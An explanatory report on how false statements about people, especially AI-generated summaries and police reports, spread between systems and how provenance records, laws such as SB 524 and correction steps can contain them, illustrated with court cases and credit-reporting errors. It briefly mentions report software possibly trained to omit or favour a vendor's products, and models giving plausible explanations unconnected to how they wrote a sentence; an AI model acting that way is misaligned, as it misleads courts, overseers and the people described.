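| Permitted uses | This application only, until 6 May 2027 |

Anyone who reads the statement next to the passage can see the mistake in seconds, without opening the file. The record gives the agency the contradicting evidence at the handoff, before scoring, though it doesn't prevent the error.

The passage must appear word for word in the source. A language model asked to support its own summary may invent a plausible quotation, but an ordinary program can search the letter for the quotation and reject it if it isn't there. The search also catches many invented claims, because there is no passage to quote for a claim with no basis in the file. Deciding whether a genuine passage supports the statement takes judgment, and in Duarte's case the passage doesn't support it. Like claim-by-claim checking,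 these records can't reveal omissions.

The other rows matter mostly when something goes wrong later. If the agency discovers that version 3.1 confuses witnesses with the accused, it can list every statement that version produced. The time matters because a licence that was current in May may have lapsed by November. The reviewer row should show who checked the statement and what they looked at. Keeping the old text alongside each edit lets the agency tell its software's mistakes from its staff's. The permitted uses belong in the table because the ward manager wrote the letter for one job application, and a hospital might otherwise use it years later to decide on a promotion.

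### The PROV model

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops technical standards for the web, published a general model for such records, called PROV, in 2013. It has three basic elements. An *entity* is a thing, such as a letter, a summary or a score. An *activity*, such as a run of the summarising program, happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity or an entity.

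Named relations connect the elements. For Duarte's field, the agency would record that:

- the summarising run *used* the reference letter, and the summary *wasGeneratedBy* that run
- the field *wasDerivedFrom* the summary, which *wasDerivedFrom* the letter
- the summarising run *wasAssociatedWith* the language model, which *actedOnBehalfOf* the agency
- the letter *wasAttributedTo* the ward manager

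A program can follow these links backwards from a score to the letter. If the letter turns out to be wrong, the program can follow them forwards to find everything that depends on it. The links also show when two entries that seem to corroborate each other were copied from the same letter, even if a language model has reworded one of them.

PROV has no standard item for a confidence figure or a list of permitted uses, so the agency would have to add its own, and the hospital's software would have to be programmed to interpret them.

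### What a confidence figure refers to

Numbers pass easily between programs, and their meaning often stays behind. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, review research on what happens to signs of uncertainty when they move from one part of a system to another. Such a sign may be a model's probability, a checker's score or a hedge in the text. They write a complete statement of uncertainty as

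$$u = \langle s, o, d, r, (a, c) \rangle$$

The signal is *s*, such as 0.97, and *o* is what it is about. The signal serves decision *d* and becomes available at *r*, such as a database or a warning on a screen. The person or system whose uncertainty it expresses is *a*, and the one who acts on it is *c*. If a program passes on only *s*, the next program has to rely on assumptions about the other five.

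In Duarte's record, 0.97 is the extractor's confidence that the summary reports disciplinary proceedings, which it does. A scoring program that receives only the number may treat it as the probability that she was found guilty of something. These two probabilities can be very different, as with the licence flags, most of which would be false even if the extractor never misread a summary.

The decision that a confidence figure supports can also change. To choose which files a reviewer should open first, the agency only needs a figure that tends to be lower for doubtful fields. To accept every field above 0.95 without review, it must know how often fields above that line are wrong. Programs also combine figures. If eleven fields have a confidence of 0.99 and the disciplinary field has 0.40, the average for the profile is 0.94, and someone who sees only the average would not suspect a problem.

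Xia and colleagues point out that later human oversight cannot restore a signal that the system dropped between components. A reviewer who receives only Duarte's score can't know that the ward manager wrote "as far as I recall". The review gives engineers terms for describing these shifts. Its main worked example is an assistant that answers staff questions about purchasing rules, but this is an illustration and can't show how often the shifts cause wrong decisions.

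### Draft One and the missing first draft

The best-documented dispute over provenance concerns police reports. Draft One, the Axon program that wrote that a Heber City officer had turned into a frog, generates text from the audio and leaves bracketed gaps for the officer to fill in or delete. The officer edits the text, signs an acknowledgement and copies the result into the police report. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, examined police records, user manuals and marketing material and found that the program did not save its first draft or any later version, so once the window was closed, only the officer could say, from memory, which sentences the software had written (EFF, 2025).

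A suspect may say "yeah" throughout a conversation just to show that they are listening, and a report may record this as agreement or a confession. Without the software's draft, a court cannot tell whether the software or the officer misread the word. An officer accused of lying in a report could also blame the software. EFF called on prosecutors to refuse reports drafted with such software, as the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, had already done. According to Criminal Legal News, a September 2024 memo from that office described a Draft One report that placed an officer at a crime scene where the officer had not been.

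In a recorded discussion that EFF quotes, Axon's senior product manager for generative AI said that the company did not store the original draft because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Axon kept the edited text only if the officer submitted it to Axon's own records system. Another Axon manager compared the draft to unsaved versions in a word processor, which nobody expects police to keep.

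EFF replied that a word processor holds one person's thoughts, whereas a Draft One report has two contributors. EFF's argument is the stronger one where the text goes beyond the recording. An officer who types "he made a threatening gesture" and then deletes it has reconsidered something they saw. Draft One worked only from dialogue when EFF examined it, so a gesture in its draft would be an inference from what people said.

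Axon's logs recorded whether an officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but not what the draft contained. Departments also could not easily list the reports written with Draft One. Lafayette's police told EFF that they could not search for them. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office found more than 3,000 from about four months by searching for the words "draft one", which worked because the office required a disclosure in each report. Axon tracked which reports used the product, and exported the list for a Colorado department that had received a records request.

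In a later and less prominent notice from June 2025, Axon (2025) describes a project that compares the generated draft with the final report and stores the results, so the drafts must have lasted at least long enough to compare. In an undated description of a feature that learns a department's style, Axon states that original drafts "remain unchanged in their source systems", which suggests that some installations now keep them. Axon's product card advertises reports on how many drafts each officer generates and submits or copies. These reports address part of EFF's complaint about counting use, but a count can't show who wrote a sentence. Axon also states on the card that "creativity is turned off". This probably means that the model uses its most likely words, which makes its text more repeatable but doesn't make it true.

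### California's SB 524

Governor Newsom signed SB 524 on 10 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. Supporting the bill, Kate Chatfield, who leads the state's public defenders' association, warned in a California State Senate press release that "police narratives become the default truth". Her warning is close to Haber's point about authority.

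The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 524*, requires four things of a police report that AI wrote in whole or in part:

- It must name every AI program used and state prominently that AI wrote all or part of it.
- The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true.
- The police agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report.
- For the same period, it must keep an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any footage the AI worked from.

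Under California's 2025 law, a draft does not count as an officer's statement. This addresses one worry behind Axon's design, that a defence lawyer might use an unedited draft as if the officer had said it. Companies may not sell or share the police data their software processes, but they may look at it to fix problems, reduce bias and improve accuracy. Utah's SB 180, also from 2025, requires a disclaimer and an officer's certification. EFF considers both laws progress and California's the stronger. After California's law was signed, EFF noted that departments would need Axon to change Draft One, or officers would have to save the drafts themselves.

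The law covers the source recording, the person and the early text, but unlike the agency's record, it does not cover the software's version or the passage behind each claim. It also requires saving only "the first draft created". An officer can generate several drafts from the same audio, and if the officer discards the first and edits the second, a comparison with the saved draft will attribute the software's changes to the officer. The disclosure appears in the report, so a program that copies only a plate number from the report into another database will not carry over the disclosure.

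A saved draft also can't show what the software left out. Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, argues that companies selling several products to police have an interest in what reports contain, and could train the software to omit their other products from its narratives or describe them favourably. This is an argument about incentives. Detecting such omissions would require comparing the report with the footage, because the draft and the final report would both lack the detail.

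### Maricopa County

In November 2026, an Arizona court considered a state trooper's report on a man arrested on suspicion of drink-driving. The report listed open containers in the car and six out of six signs of intoxication in roadside tests. It ended with a brief note that the trooper had used a program called Truleo and that the content reflected the trooper's own observations. According to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026), Daniel Fenzel, a commissioner of the Maricopa County Superior Court, said that the court could not weigh whether AI had written the allegations, and so could not determine probable cause. Fenzel ordered the man's release but allowed the case to continue. Nobody has shown that anything in the report was false, and a lawyer for the state police said in response to the ruling that troopers must check each draft against the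 footage and that a supervisor reviews it.

On 10 November the Maricopa County Attorney's Office emailed police agencies about disclosing AI use in police narratives. Grigg's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (2026) covered the email for the television station ABC15. According to The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026), the office's liaison with police, Tom Van Dorn, acknowledged that prosecutors did not yet know what judges expected, and offered a template. In the template, the officer declares that AI served "solely as an administrative writing aid" for grammar, organisation, formatting and clarity, and that all factual information came from the officer's own investigation.

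That wording could be accurate for an officer who typed an account and had software tidy it. But Draft One writes the first version of the facts from the audio. An officer who put the template under a Draft One narrative would add a false statement about the narrative's origin, and nobody could prove it was false without the first draft.

Two days after the email, police in the town of Gilbert arrested a woman after a family dispute, and the report carried Draft One's standard acknowledgement. Fenzel found no probable cause for the most serious charge, aggravated assault, mainly because the narrative did not establish that the alleged victim had reason to fear immediate injury. Fenzel found probable cause for two lesser charges but gave the evidence limited weight because the report contained so little about how much the AI had contributed. The two rulings suggest that judges may want to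 know which parts of a report the software wrote, and a one-line disclosure doesn't include that information.

### Limits of provenance

A statement with a complete record can still be false. If the ward manager had confused Duarte with another nurse, the finding would be wrong even though every row of the record was correct. Detailed records may even make an error more convincing because, as Haber explains, a statement with a source, a timestamp and a reviewer's name looks as though someone has verified it.

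Labels also get lost. Staff copy the text they need and leave behind the note at the bottom, and a hospital database with no field for provenance discards it. Some people also have a reason to remove labels deliberately. The trooper's disclosure in Arizona led to a suspect's release, while a report without one would probably not have raised questions about AI. Courts that penalise vague disclosures without checking for missing ones may lead officers to stop disclosing AI use. The agency and the hospital could reduce accidental losses by having their software reject any statement that arrives without its record.

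A language model may also ignore a source label that reaches it, as small models did in the experiment with reprinted news reports. So an ordinary program should use the source record, for example by counting all statements from the same letter as one.

Longer storage puts people's privacy at risk. To make its statements checkable, the agency would have to keep references and recorded phone interviews for thousands of people it rejected. Duarte's letter also contains information about the colleague who made the drug error, who never applied to the agency and may not know that it holds the letter. A data breach or a court order could expose all of this, and European data protection law forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires. Axon's manager alluded to a similar concern when he told police they would not have to worry about "extra copies floating around".

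One compromise is to keep only the passage from the letter, although later readers would lack the surrounding sentences. Another is to keep a statement and its source for the same length of time, as SB 524 does for reports and first drafts. This works only if everyone who receives the statement follows the rule. If the agency deletes Duarte's letter after a year and the hospital keeps "Failed agency screening" for ten, the hospital will rely for nine years on a judgment that nobody can check.

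## What the no-fly list and other databases show about false records

Institutions shared false records about people long before language models wrote any. Courts and regulators have described several cases in detail, including how the false information got in, which systems copied it, who could see it and what finally removed it. None of the cases below involved generative AI, so they are better evidence of how connected systems handle a false entry than of how often AI would create one.

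### Rahinah Ibrahim and the no-fly list

Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian architect, was studying for a doctorate at Stanford University in November 2004 when an FBI agent, Kevin Kelley, filled in a form about her. The form listed six databases that officials use to screen travellers and visa applicants, and its instructions were to tick the ones she should *not* be in. Kelley ticked the four he wanted her in, including a list for extra airport screening and the State Department's visa database. He left the other two boxes blank, which nominated her to a border inspection system and to the no-fly list of people airlines must refuse to carry.

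Two rulings describe what followed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security* (2014) after a five-day trial. In *Ibrahim v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2019), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit recounted the history to decide how much the government owed Ibrahim's lawyers.

The form's design made the mistake hard to catch. A blank box counted as a nomination, so if an agent ticked nothing, the person went onto every appropriate list. A form filled in backwards looked just like a correct one, and nothing on Kelley's form recorded what he wanted.

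The nomination went to the Terrorist Screening Center, a multi-agency office that the FBI administers. The center keeps a central database and exports entries to other agencies' lists, including the no-fly list, the visa database and lists for Canada and Australia. Each agency then acts on its own copy.

On 2 January 2005 Ibrahim went to San Francisco airport with her 14-year-old daughter to fly to a conference in Hawaii. She was recovering from surgery and needed a wheelchair. Airline staff found her name on the list and called the police, who handcuffed her and held her for about two hours. Around the same time, the center decided that she should not have been on the no-fly list, and an inspector told her that her name was off it. The next day someone at the airport told her that she was on it again, or still on it. She flew anyway, with a boarding pass that marked her for extra screening.

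Ibrahim's no-fly entry had lasted about two months at most, but other records about her lasted much longer. On 3 January a State Department official wrote to a colleague about a stack of visas, including Ibrahim's, that were waiting to be revoked because of entries from the FBI's gang and terrorism office. The official wrote that the entries contained "virtually no derogatory information" and that the only way to learn the reason for each was to contact the case agent, which would take too long. The official decided to treat the existence of an investigation as enough to indicate that the person might be ineligible.

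The department revoked her student visa on 31 January. Another official told the embassy in Kuala Lumpur that the approach was to "revoke first and resolve the issues later", and guessed that Ibrahim would probably qualify for a new visa. But the department also put a warning in its visa database that she might be inadmissible under the terrorism section of immigration law. The warning was based on the revocation, which was based on the investigation. No fact about Ibrahim's conduct emerged at trial as a basis for either the warning or the revocation.

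Her status then changed repeatedly, as the Ninth Circuit recounts:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 2005 | The government takes her off the extra-screening list and, around the same time, adds her to the lists for Canada and Australia |
| February 2006 | An official requests her removal from all watchlists |
| September 2006 | The government removes her from the central database |
| March 2007 | It puts her back |
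| May 2007 | It removes her again |
| October 2009 | It puts her back under a secret exception to its usual standard of suspicion |
| December 2009 | A consular officer refuses her a visa and writes "(Terrorist)" on the form |

The court record doesn't explain the 2005 additions or either 2007 change. It also doesn't show whether the 2006 removal from the central database reached all the lists that other agencies had copied from it.

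Ibrahim could see none of this, since people on the lists received no notice. She filed a complaint form in March 2005. Almost a year later, the government replied that it had modified records where it found a correction was warranted, but did not say whether hers were among them. Under the complaints system that followed in 2007, the center's reviewers worked from existing records and did no new fieldwork, although they could contact the nominating agency. A reviewer who compared the no-fly list with Kelley's form would have found that they matched.

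Ibrahim's lawsuit uncovered the cause. She sued in January 2006, and the government fought the case through two appeals. In May 2013 it disclosed that it had put her on the no-fly list inadvertently. Kelley learned of his mistake only that September, when her lawyers questioned him under oath, almost nine years after he had filled in the form. The center had known since January 2005 that the entry was wrong, but apparently nobody had told Kelley, who alone could explain it.

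In January 2014 Judge William Alsup ordered the government to search ten named databases and lists, remove every reference to the designations on the 2004 form or mark it as wrong in the same paragraph, and swear that it had done so. Alsup compared a false entry in the central database to "a bad credit report that will never go away". Correcting the central database would not automatically correct copies already exported from it, so each agency had to check its own.

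It is hard to know how much of Ibrahim's trouble came from the form. The wrongly ticked boxes led to her arrest, but Kelley had meant to put her in the visa database, and the official who revoked her visa relied on the investigation. She might have lost the visa even if the form had been correct. The government kept its reasons for the 2009 listing secret but conceded at trial that she was not, and never had been, a threat to national security. Alsup did not decide whether her later troubles came from the original error. The clean-up was meant partly to assure her that any further trouble had some other cause. As of January 2019, she had not been able to return to the United States.

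A smaller error occurred during the trial. Ibrahim's daughter Raihan Mustafa Kamal, an American citizen born in Seattle, was due to fly in from Kuala Lumpur to testify. Officials matched her to a watchlist record in a category used to decide whether foreigners may enter the country, which doesn't apply to citizens. Within six minutes they saw that she appeared to be a citizen, but the airline's passenger data had no citizenship information, so they asked for a check at the airport. The email to the airline only asked staff to phone when she checked in, but its subject line began "POSSIBLE NO BOARD REQUEST". She missed her flight. Officials corrected her record the next day. The error was short-lived because a judge and two sets of lawyers were already examining the case.

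### Terrorist alerts on credit reports

In 2002, TransUnion, one of the three big American credit reporting companies, began selling an add-on to its credit checks that searched for customers' names on a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. American firms generally may not do business with people on the list. The software checked only first and last names, not dates of birth or anything else, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). If both names matched, TransUnion put an alert on the credit report.

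In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car from a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California. TransUnion's name-screening product was supposed to report a "potential match", but the report the dealer received stated that his name "matches" one in the Treasury's database. A salesman then told Ramirez that he was on a "terrorist list", and his wife bought the car in her own name. The claim became stronger at each step, although nobody had learned anything new about him.

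Ramirez asked TransUnion for his credit file the next day. The copy it sent left out the alert, which arrived in a separate letter, so a customer who read only the file would not have seen the alert that the car dealer saw. TransUnion eventually removed the alert from his file, but that did not help other people whose names the software had matched in the same way.

Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people who had received similar letters over seven months. A jury awarded them more than $60 million, which an appeals court cut to about $40 million. The Supreme Court overturned the award in June 2021, by five votes to four. Businesses had received reports on only 1,853 members of the group during those months, and the Court held that only those members had suffered the concrete harm that a federal lawsuit for damages requires. Courthouse News reported that Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared the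 false alerts about the other 6,332 to a defamatory letter left in a desk drawer. An imminent and substantial risk of future harm could justify a court order to prevent that harm, but not damages.

Four justices disagreed, including Clarence Thomas, who argued in dissent that common sense shows it is harmful to be told that one may be a terrorist, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled* (2021). The desk-drawer comparison also fits a database poorly, because a letter in a drawer stays there unless someone decides to send it, and TransUnion's business was sending files out. Under the majority's reasoning, a nurse could not sue for damages in federal court over a false disciplinary entry in a nursing agency's files that has not yet affected anything, even though the next data transfer could send it to a dozen hospitals. The majority's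 position is easier to defend as a rule about compensation, since it is hard to put a price on something that may never happen.

### Warrants and gang files

Some false records were true when they were entered. In *Arizona v. Evans* (1995), Phoenix police stopped Isaac Evans for driving the wrong way down a one-way street, and the computer in the patrol car showed a warrant for his arrest. A court had cancelled the warrant 17 days earlier, but the cancellation had not reached the police computer. The officer arrested Evans and found marijuana in the car.

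In *Herring v. United States* (2009), an investigator in Coffee County, Alabama, asked a clerk whether Bennie Dean Herring had any outstanding warrants. Coffee County had none, but a clerk in neighbouring Dale County found one in that county's database. She then looked for the paper copy, couldn't find it, and learned that the court had recalled the warrant five months earlier. Her check caught the error and she phoned back within about 15 minutes, but the police had not waited for the result before arresting Herring and finding methamphetamine and a pistol.

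In both cases the Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use the evidence. The majority in *Herring* reasoned that courts exclude evidence to deter police misconduct, and that excluding it over one clerk's isolated mistake would deter little. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg replied that excluding the evidence would give police a reason to keep accurate records. The majority said the result might differ if errors were systemic, but a defendant who knows about one stale warrant has no easy way to find others.

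The criminologist Sarah Lageson's *Criminally Bad Data* (2023) quotes Ginsburg's dissents in both cases. In *Evans*, Ginsburg wrote that "computerization greatly amplifies an error's effect", because one wrong entry can reach every agency that shares the database. Prompt correction therefore matters more than it did with paper files.

CalGang, a database of suspected gang members kept by California police agencies, shows what can happen when officers enter conclusions that nobody checks against the files. In 2016 the State Auditor compared the entries for 100 people with the agencies' own records and found too little evidence to include 13 of them. Officers had to record which criteria each person met, such as admitting membership or wearing gang clothing, and almost a quarter of the criteria recorded in the sample lacked adequate support.

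The auditors also found 42 people whose recorded birth dates made them less than a year old when officers entered them in CalGang. For 28 of them, the recorded grounds included admitting to being a gang member. Most were presumably older people with mistyped birth dates. Entries were supposed to expire after five years without new evidence, but more than 600 had later removal dates, many of them over a century away. A simple rule could have caught both kinds of error, but finding the 13 people required comparing entries with the paper files.

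### From court files to background checks

Police and court records also supply a large private background-check industry. Lageson cites estimates that 94% of American employers and about 90% of landlords use background checks, and that one firm, Checkr, processes about a million reports a month. These companies copy records from many public agencies and combine them, which introduces new errors.

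Some errors come from how the copies identify people. State police may file records by fingerprint or social security number, while the court records that are easier to obtain may contain only a name and date of birth. In 2012 a Cleveland newspaper reported that a background check had attributed a sex offence to a job applicant named Mark Johnson, and that a check for another job a year earlier had given him a drug conviction. Correcting either report would not have prevented the other, because both attached other people's records to a common name.

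Missing outcomes are another source of errors. When prosecutors drop a case and nobody tells the state's central records office, the arrest stays on file with no outcome, and an employer may read it as a pending charge. Lageson cites a California study in which 35% of criminal cases in the state's records had no final outcome, and 75% of people had at least one such case. The person usually has to get the record corrected, often by going to the courthouse where the case began and paying for the paperwork, and the employer may hire someone else in the meantime.

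A lawsuit against a data company, the Source for Public Data, gives examples of both problems. According to the complaint, Robert McBride lost a surveying job in 2016 because a background check listed convictions for charges that had been dismissed. Tyrone Henderson lost several jobs because the company's report included the felonies of a different Tyrone Henderson in Pennsylvania. He repeatedly asked the company for a copy of his file and got no answer.

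The company argued that any errors came from state databases and that it only republished their records. It relied on Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what others post. A district court accepted this defence, but a federal appeals court reversed the decision in 2022. Anyone who passes on data from another source could make the same argument. If it had succeeded, Henderson could only have complained to a state whose own records might have been correct, because the error was in matching another man's felonies to him.

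Lageson reports several high error rates. One analysis of 200 New York criminal records found errors in 80% of them, and a federal analysis found that a system for checking government workers reported criminal histories incorrectly 42% of the time. In a New Jersey study by Lageson and a colleague, nearly all of the 101 participants had at least one error in a private background check. These rates mostly count people or records with any error, including trivial ones, so they can't be compared directly with the share of false claims in AI-written notes. They do undercut the idea that AI-generated statements enter otherwise accurate systems.

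### Three weeks of wrong credit scores

A code change at Equifax, another of the big three credit reporting companies, put false information into a chain without anyone making a mistake about a particular person. On 17 March 2022 its staff changed the code on a server that calculates credit scores. After the change, scoring models on the server that depend on dates used a fixed date instead of the current one, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024). A model that counts the months since a missed payment, for example, would get the number wrong. In January 2025 the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, found that the company had put "test code" into a live system (*Equifax, Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*, 2025).

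Equifax kept sending lenders wrong scores for more than two weeks after it began investigating on 22 March. It made a partial fix on 6 April and finished on 8 April. It maintains that the information in credit reports was unaffected. If so, borrowers who checked their reports would have found no sign of the error. Lenders could not have told a wrong score from a correct one by looking at it either.

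Equifax estimated that about 51,000 people in Pennsylvania and about 76,000 in New York got lower scores than they should have, according to National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*. The company said that fewer than 300,000 people nationwide had their scores shift by 25 points or more. As with the agency's cut-off of 60, a shift of that size matters only to people near a lender's threshold, who could be refused a loan or charged a higher interest rate.

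Fixing the code did not change decisions that lenders had already made. Equifax paid Pennsylvania $485,000 and agreed to keep reimbursing lenders so that they could compensate customers. It also settled with New York for $725,000. A class action on behalf of about 4 million people then led to a proposed $100 million settlement. The group's lawyers called it "by far the largest" class settlement under the federal credit reporting law, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta's Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (2026).

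A judge gave the settlement preliminary approval on 17 August 2026, according to Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026). Kiplinger reports that the final approval hearing is on 22 January 2027 and that Equifax denies wrongdoing. The fund averages $25 a person before costs, which is very little for someone who lost a mortgage but generous for someone whose score moved by a point.

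### What the cases have in common

The cases differ most in how the false entry came to light.

| Case | How long the entry lasted | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim | Up to two months on the no-fly list, with related records for years | An arrest, then a lawsuit |
| Evans | 17 days | An arrest, after which police contacted the court |
| Herring | Five months | A clerk's search for the paper warrant |
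| CalGang | Up to a century, by the recorded removal dates | A state audit |
| Henderson | Several years, according to the lawsuit | A string of job rejections |
| Equifax | 22 days | An investigation by the company |

In most of these cases, people learned about their entry only when someone acted on it. The systems were built so that agencies, lenders and employers could look people up, and letting people see their own entries was at most a secondary function.

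Recipients also treated the existence of a record as evidence. The visa official knew that the entries in the stack contained almost no information but acted on them anyway, because checking each one would have taken too long. The car salesman and the Phoenix police officer had even less reason to doubt what they saw. Each of them followed a sensible local rule, such as refusing to sell to people on the Treasury's list, but these rules worked only if the records were accurate.

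Correcting one record rarely corrected the others. The Alabama court recalled Herring's warrant, and the screening center took Ibrahim off the no-fly list, but no procedure reliably passed those changes on to every system that held a copy or had acted on one. Equifax is a partial exception, because one company ran the faulty server and could correct all future scores by fixing it.

These cases all reached a court, an auditor or a regulator, so they can't show what usually happens. They leave out errors that a clerk fixed the same day and errors that nobody ever noticed, so the durations in the table don't indicate how long a typical false entry lasts.

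### Clerical errors and generated ones

Kelley's form contained ticks and blanks, whereas an AI-written summary would probably have contained sentences giving reasons. An official who saw that an entry had nothing behind it had at least a chance to become suspicious, but a fluent paragraph about a student's travel plans and religious contacts would have made the same entry look well founded. Still, an empty record is a limited safeguard, since the official revoked Ibrahim's visa anyway.

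Detail can also help a checker. If the alert on Ramirez's credit report had included the listed man's date of birth, the dealer could have compared it with his driving licence. Likewise, the agency can look up a generated claim that names a licence and a date, whereas a ticked box gives it nothing specific to check. This only helps if someone has the time to check and access to a source, which the visa official lacked.

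Rules that look for impossible values catch many clerical errors but should catch far fewer generated ones. Mistyped dates, for example, made some people recorded as admitted gang members appear to be infants, and a one-line rule would find every such record. A language model writes what is probable, so if it gets a person's age wrong, it will usually give an adult's age, which such a rule would miss.

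Older systems also made errors in large numbers. TransUnion's name matching produced thousands of false alerts, and one change to Equifax's code affected millions of scores. But errors in AI-generated summaries are harder to trace. Equifax's wrong scores had one cause and a start and end date, so the company could work out whose scores had changed. If the agency's model writes 10,000 summaries of 30 claims each and 2% of the claims are false, the 6,000 false claims have no common cause and are mixed in with 294,000 true ones. Fixing the software afterwards would not reveal which claims were false.

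Variation between runs is the most useful difference for detection. TransUnion's software would have matched Ramirez's name on every run, so repeating the check would have confirmed the mistake. A language model can write a different summary each time, just as DeepSeek's model gave three different birthdays for Kalai. The agency could therefore generate two summaries of each file, extract the fields from both and send any disagreement to a person. Suppose the model makes a particular error on a share *q* of its runs over one file. If the first summary contains the error, an independent second run will leave it out with probability

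$$1-q$$

If an error appears in three runs out of ten, a second run exposes it 70% of the time. If a vague reference letter misleads the model in 19 runs out of 20, a second run exposes the error only 5% of the time. Duarte's case may be like this, since the letter mentions a hearing and a drug error and a summary has to shorten it. Repeating the run is therefore a good way to find invented claims, but it misses most misreadings caused by a vague source. It also can't detect a mistake in the source itself, such as Kelley's.

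The same variation makes an error harder to investigate later. Anyone who runs the name-matching software again on the same list will see why it flagged Ramirez. Running a language model again may produce a correct summary, and the agency still won't know why the earlier one was false. Rewording would also make an order like Alsup's harder to carry out, because agencies can search for the designations from one form more easily than for an allegation that each system words differently.

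When Ibrahim's lawyers questioned Kelley, he testified about what he had intended, which the form did not record, and the judge accepted his testimony. Nobody can question a language model in the same way. If asked why it wrote a sentence, a model will produce a plausible explanation that may have no connection with how it wrote the sentence.

One advantage of generated text over codes and scores is that the person it describes can read it. If the agency showed Duarte the sentence about disciplinary proceedings, she could explain at once that she had been a witness. Ibrahim would have learned very little from seeing Kelley's form, and a borrower whose credit score is 25 points too low cannot tell from the number that it is wrong.

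## Correcting a false statement after it has spread

By the time Ms Duarte learns of the sentence about disciplinary proceedings, the error has reached at least five places, and correcting the disciplinary field fixes only one of them. The others include the summary, her score of 48, the rejection, and the hospital group's staffing database, which holds only the words "Failed agency screening".

### Seven steps for one nurse

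The agency should take seven steps, in this order:

1. Stop using the entry. Nobody scores Duarte, rejects her or sends her record anywhere until the correction is finished.
2. Find every recipient of the field and of anything derived from it, inside the agency and outside.
3. Correct the earliest record that is wrong.
4. Recompute every field and score that depended on it.
5. Reopen the decisions that relied on those scores.
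6. Tell Duarte what was wrong, who received it and what has changed.
7. Block the old value, so that a later data feed or a new summary can't bring it back.

The chain keeps running while staff investigate, so they have to stop it first. Emptying the field could lower Duarte's score, since a scoring program may treat a blank as zero. A hospital's software may also skip anyone marked "under review." Pausing the decision is safer than marking the person, but the pause needs a deadline so that the delay doesn't amount to a rejection.

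Staff should look for the recipients of a false statement before correcting it. If a clerk overwrites the statement, a later search for records based on it will find nothing. The agency should keep the old entry, labelled as false, in a log that no scoring program reads.

The earliest wrong record in Duarte's case is the summary, because the ward manager's letter is accurate. If the ward manager had confused her with another nurse, the error would have started in the letter, which the agency has no right to rewrite. The agency would have to ask the ward manager for a new letter or attach a note to the old one.

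With a corrected summary and the field set to "no", Duarte scores 78. If the agency has updated its scoring program since May, a new run might give 74, and nobody could tell how much of the change came from the correction. Staff can separate the two effects by running the May version once with "yes" and once with "no". They also have to look for less obvious copies of the error, such as the stored rejection that would count against her next time, or the memory a program will use to write next year's summary. If the agency has already trained a program on her record as an example of a poor candidate, deleting the example won't change that program. The agency would have to retrain it or accept a small remaining effect.

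A score of 78 is above the cut-off, so the rejection was wrong, but the job has probably been filled by now. The agency can put her forward for the next suitable job and date her application from May. It can't reopen decisions that hospitals made because of "Failed agency screening". The hospitals have to do that, and someone has to ask them to, because correcting a database entry doesn't prompt anyone to review old decisions. If an applicant's corrected score is still below 60, the agency has to fix the record but can let the decision stand.

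Duarte should receive the false sentence, the passage it came from, and a list of the recipients showing which ones have confirmed the correction. She can then check the correction herself, which Ibrahim could not do because the government's reply to her about the no-fly list was vague.

### Keeping the old value out

A corrected error can return in two ways. The hospital group might send its staffing data back to the agency every month, and "Failed agency screening" would then look like the hospital's own finding. The agency might also summarise the file again next year. If the letter's wording causes the error in 19 out of 20 runs, the new summary will almost certainly repeat it.

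A block on the field prevents this better than a search for the old sentence, which would probably miss the model's new wording. The agency records that this letter does not support a disciplinary finding, and an ordinary program sends a person any new "yes" that relies on it. The block should apply only to that letter. If the nursing regulator disciplines Duarte in 2028, that finding comes from a new source and should get through.

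Under American credit law, a credit reporting company that deletes a disputed item may restore it only if the supplier certifies that the information is complete and accurate, and the company must tell the person. Deleted information may still return. Orrick (2025) reports that a court refused to dismiss claims by the regulator, the CFPB, that one such company had put deleted information back into people's files and lacked reasonable procedures to prevent it.

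### If nobody logged the recipients

Suppose the agency supplies 40 hospitals and sent Duarte's result to three of them. If it logged the recipients, it can send the correction to just those three. Otherwise, it can write to all 40, telling 37 hospitals that never received the result that something was once wrong with her screening, or it can rely on someone's memory and perhaps miss a recipient. Without a log, it also can't give Duarte a list of recipients, so she can't contact them all herself.

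The three hospitals may also have passed the result on. A correction has to go through every handoff that the error did, usually less reliably. Many data transfers send only new or changed rows, so if the agency deletes a row, nothing goes out and the recipient keeps its copy. Suppose a false entry survives each handoff 95% of the time, and each holder passes on a correction 80% of the time. After three handoffs, the error is still there 86% of the time (0.95³), but the correction arrives only 51% of the time (0.8³). The agency can make the correction more likely to arrive by sending an explicit message, "replace this entry with that one, and tell anyone you sent it to", instead of silently deleting the row.

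### Statements with no stored original

Correcting a database is simple in principle because a clerk can find the wrong line and change it, but a generated statement may have no such line. The agency's model has no entry for Duarte and composes the sentence about her when it runs. If the agency keeps only the fields, the sentence no longer exists by the time anyone complains, though its effects remain.

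A false statement is hardest to correct when a model makes it from memory. The chatbot that gave three wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai produced them from billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can edit one man's birthday in those numbers as a clerk would on a form. A developer can retrain the model or add a filter that catches the answer, but the filter may miss the same falsehood in other words.

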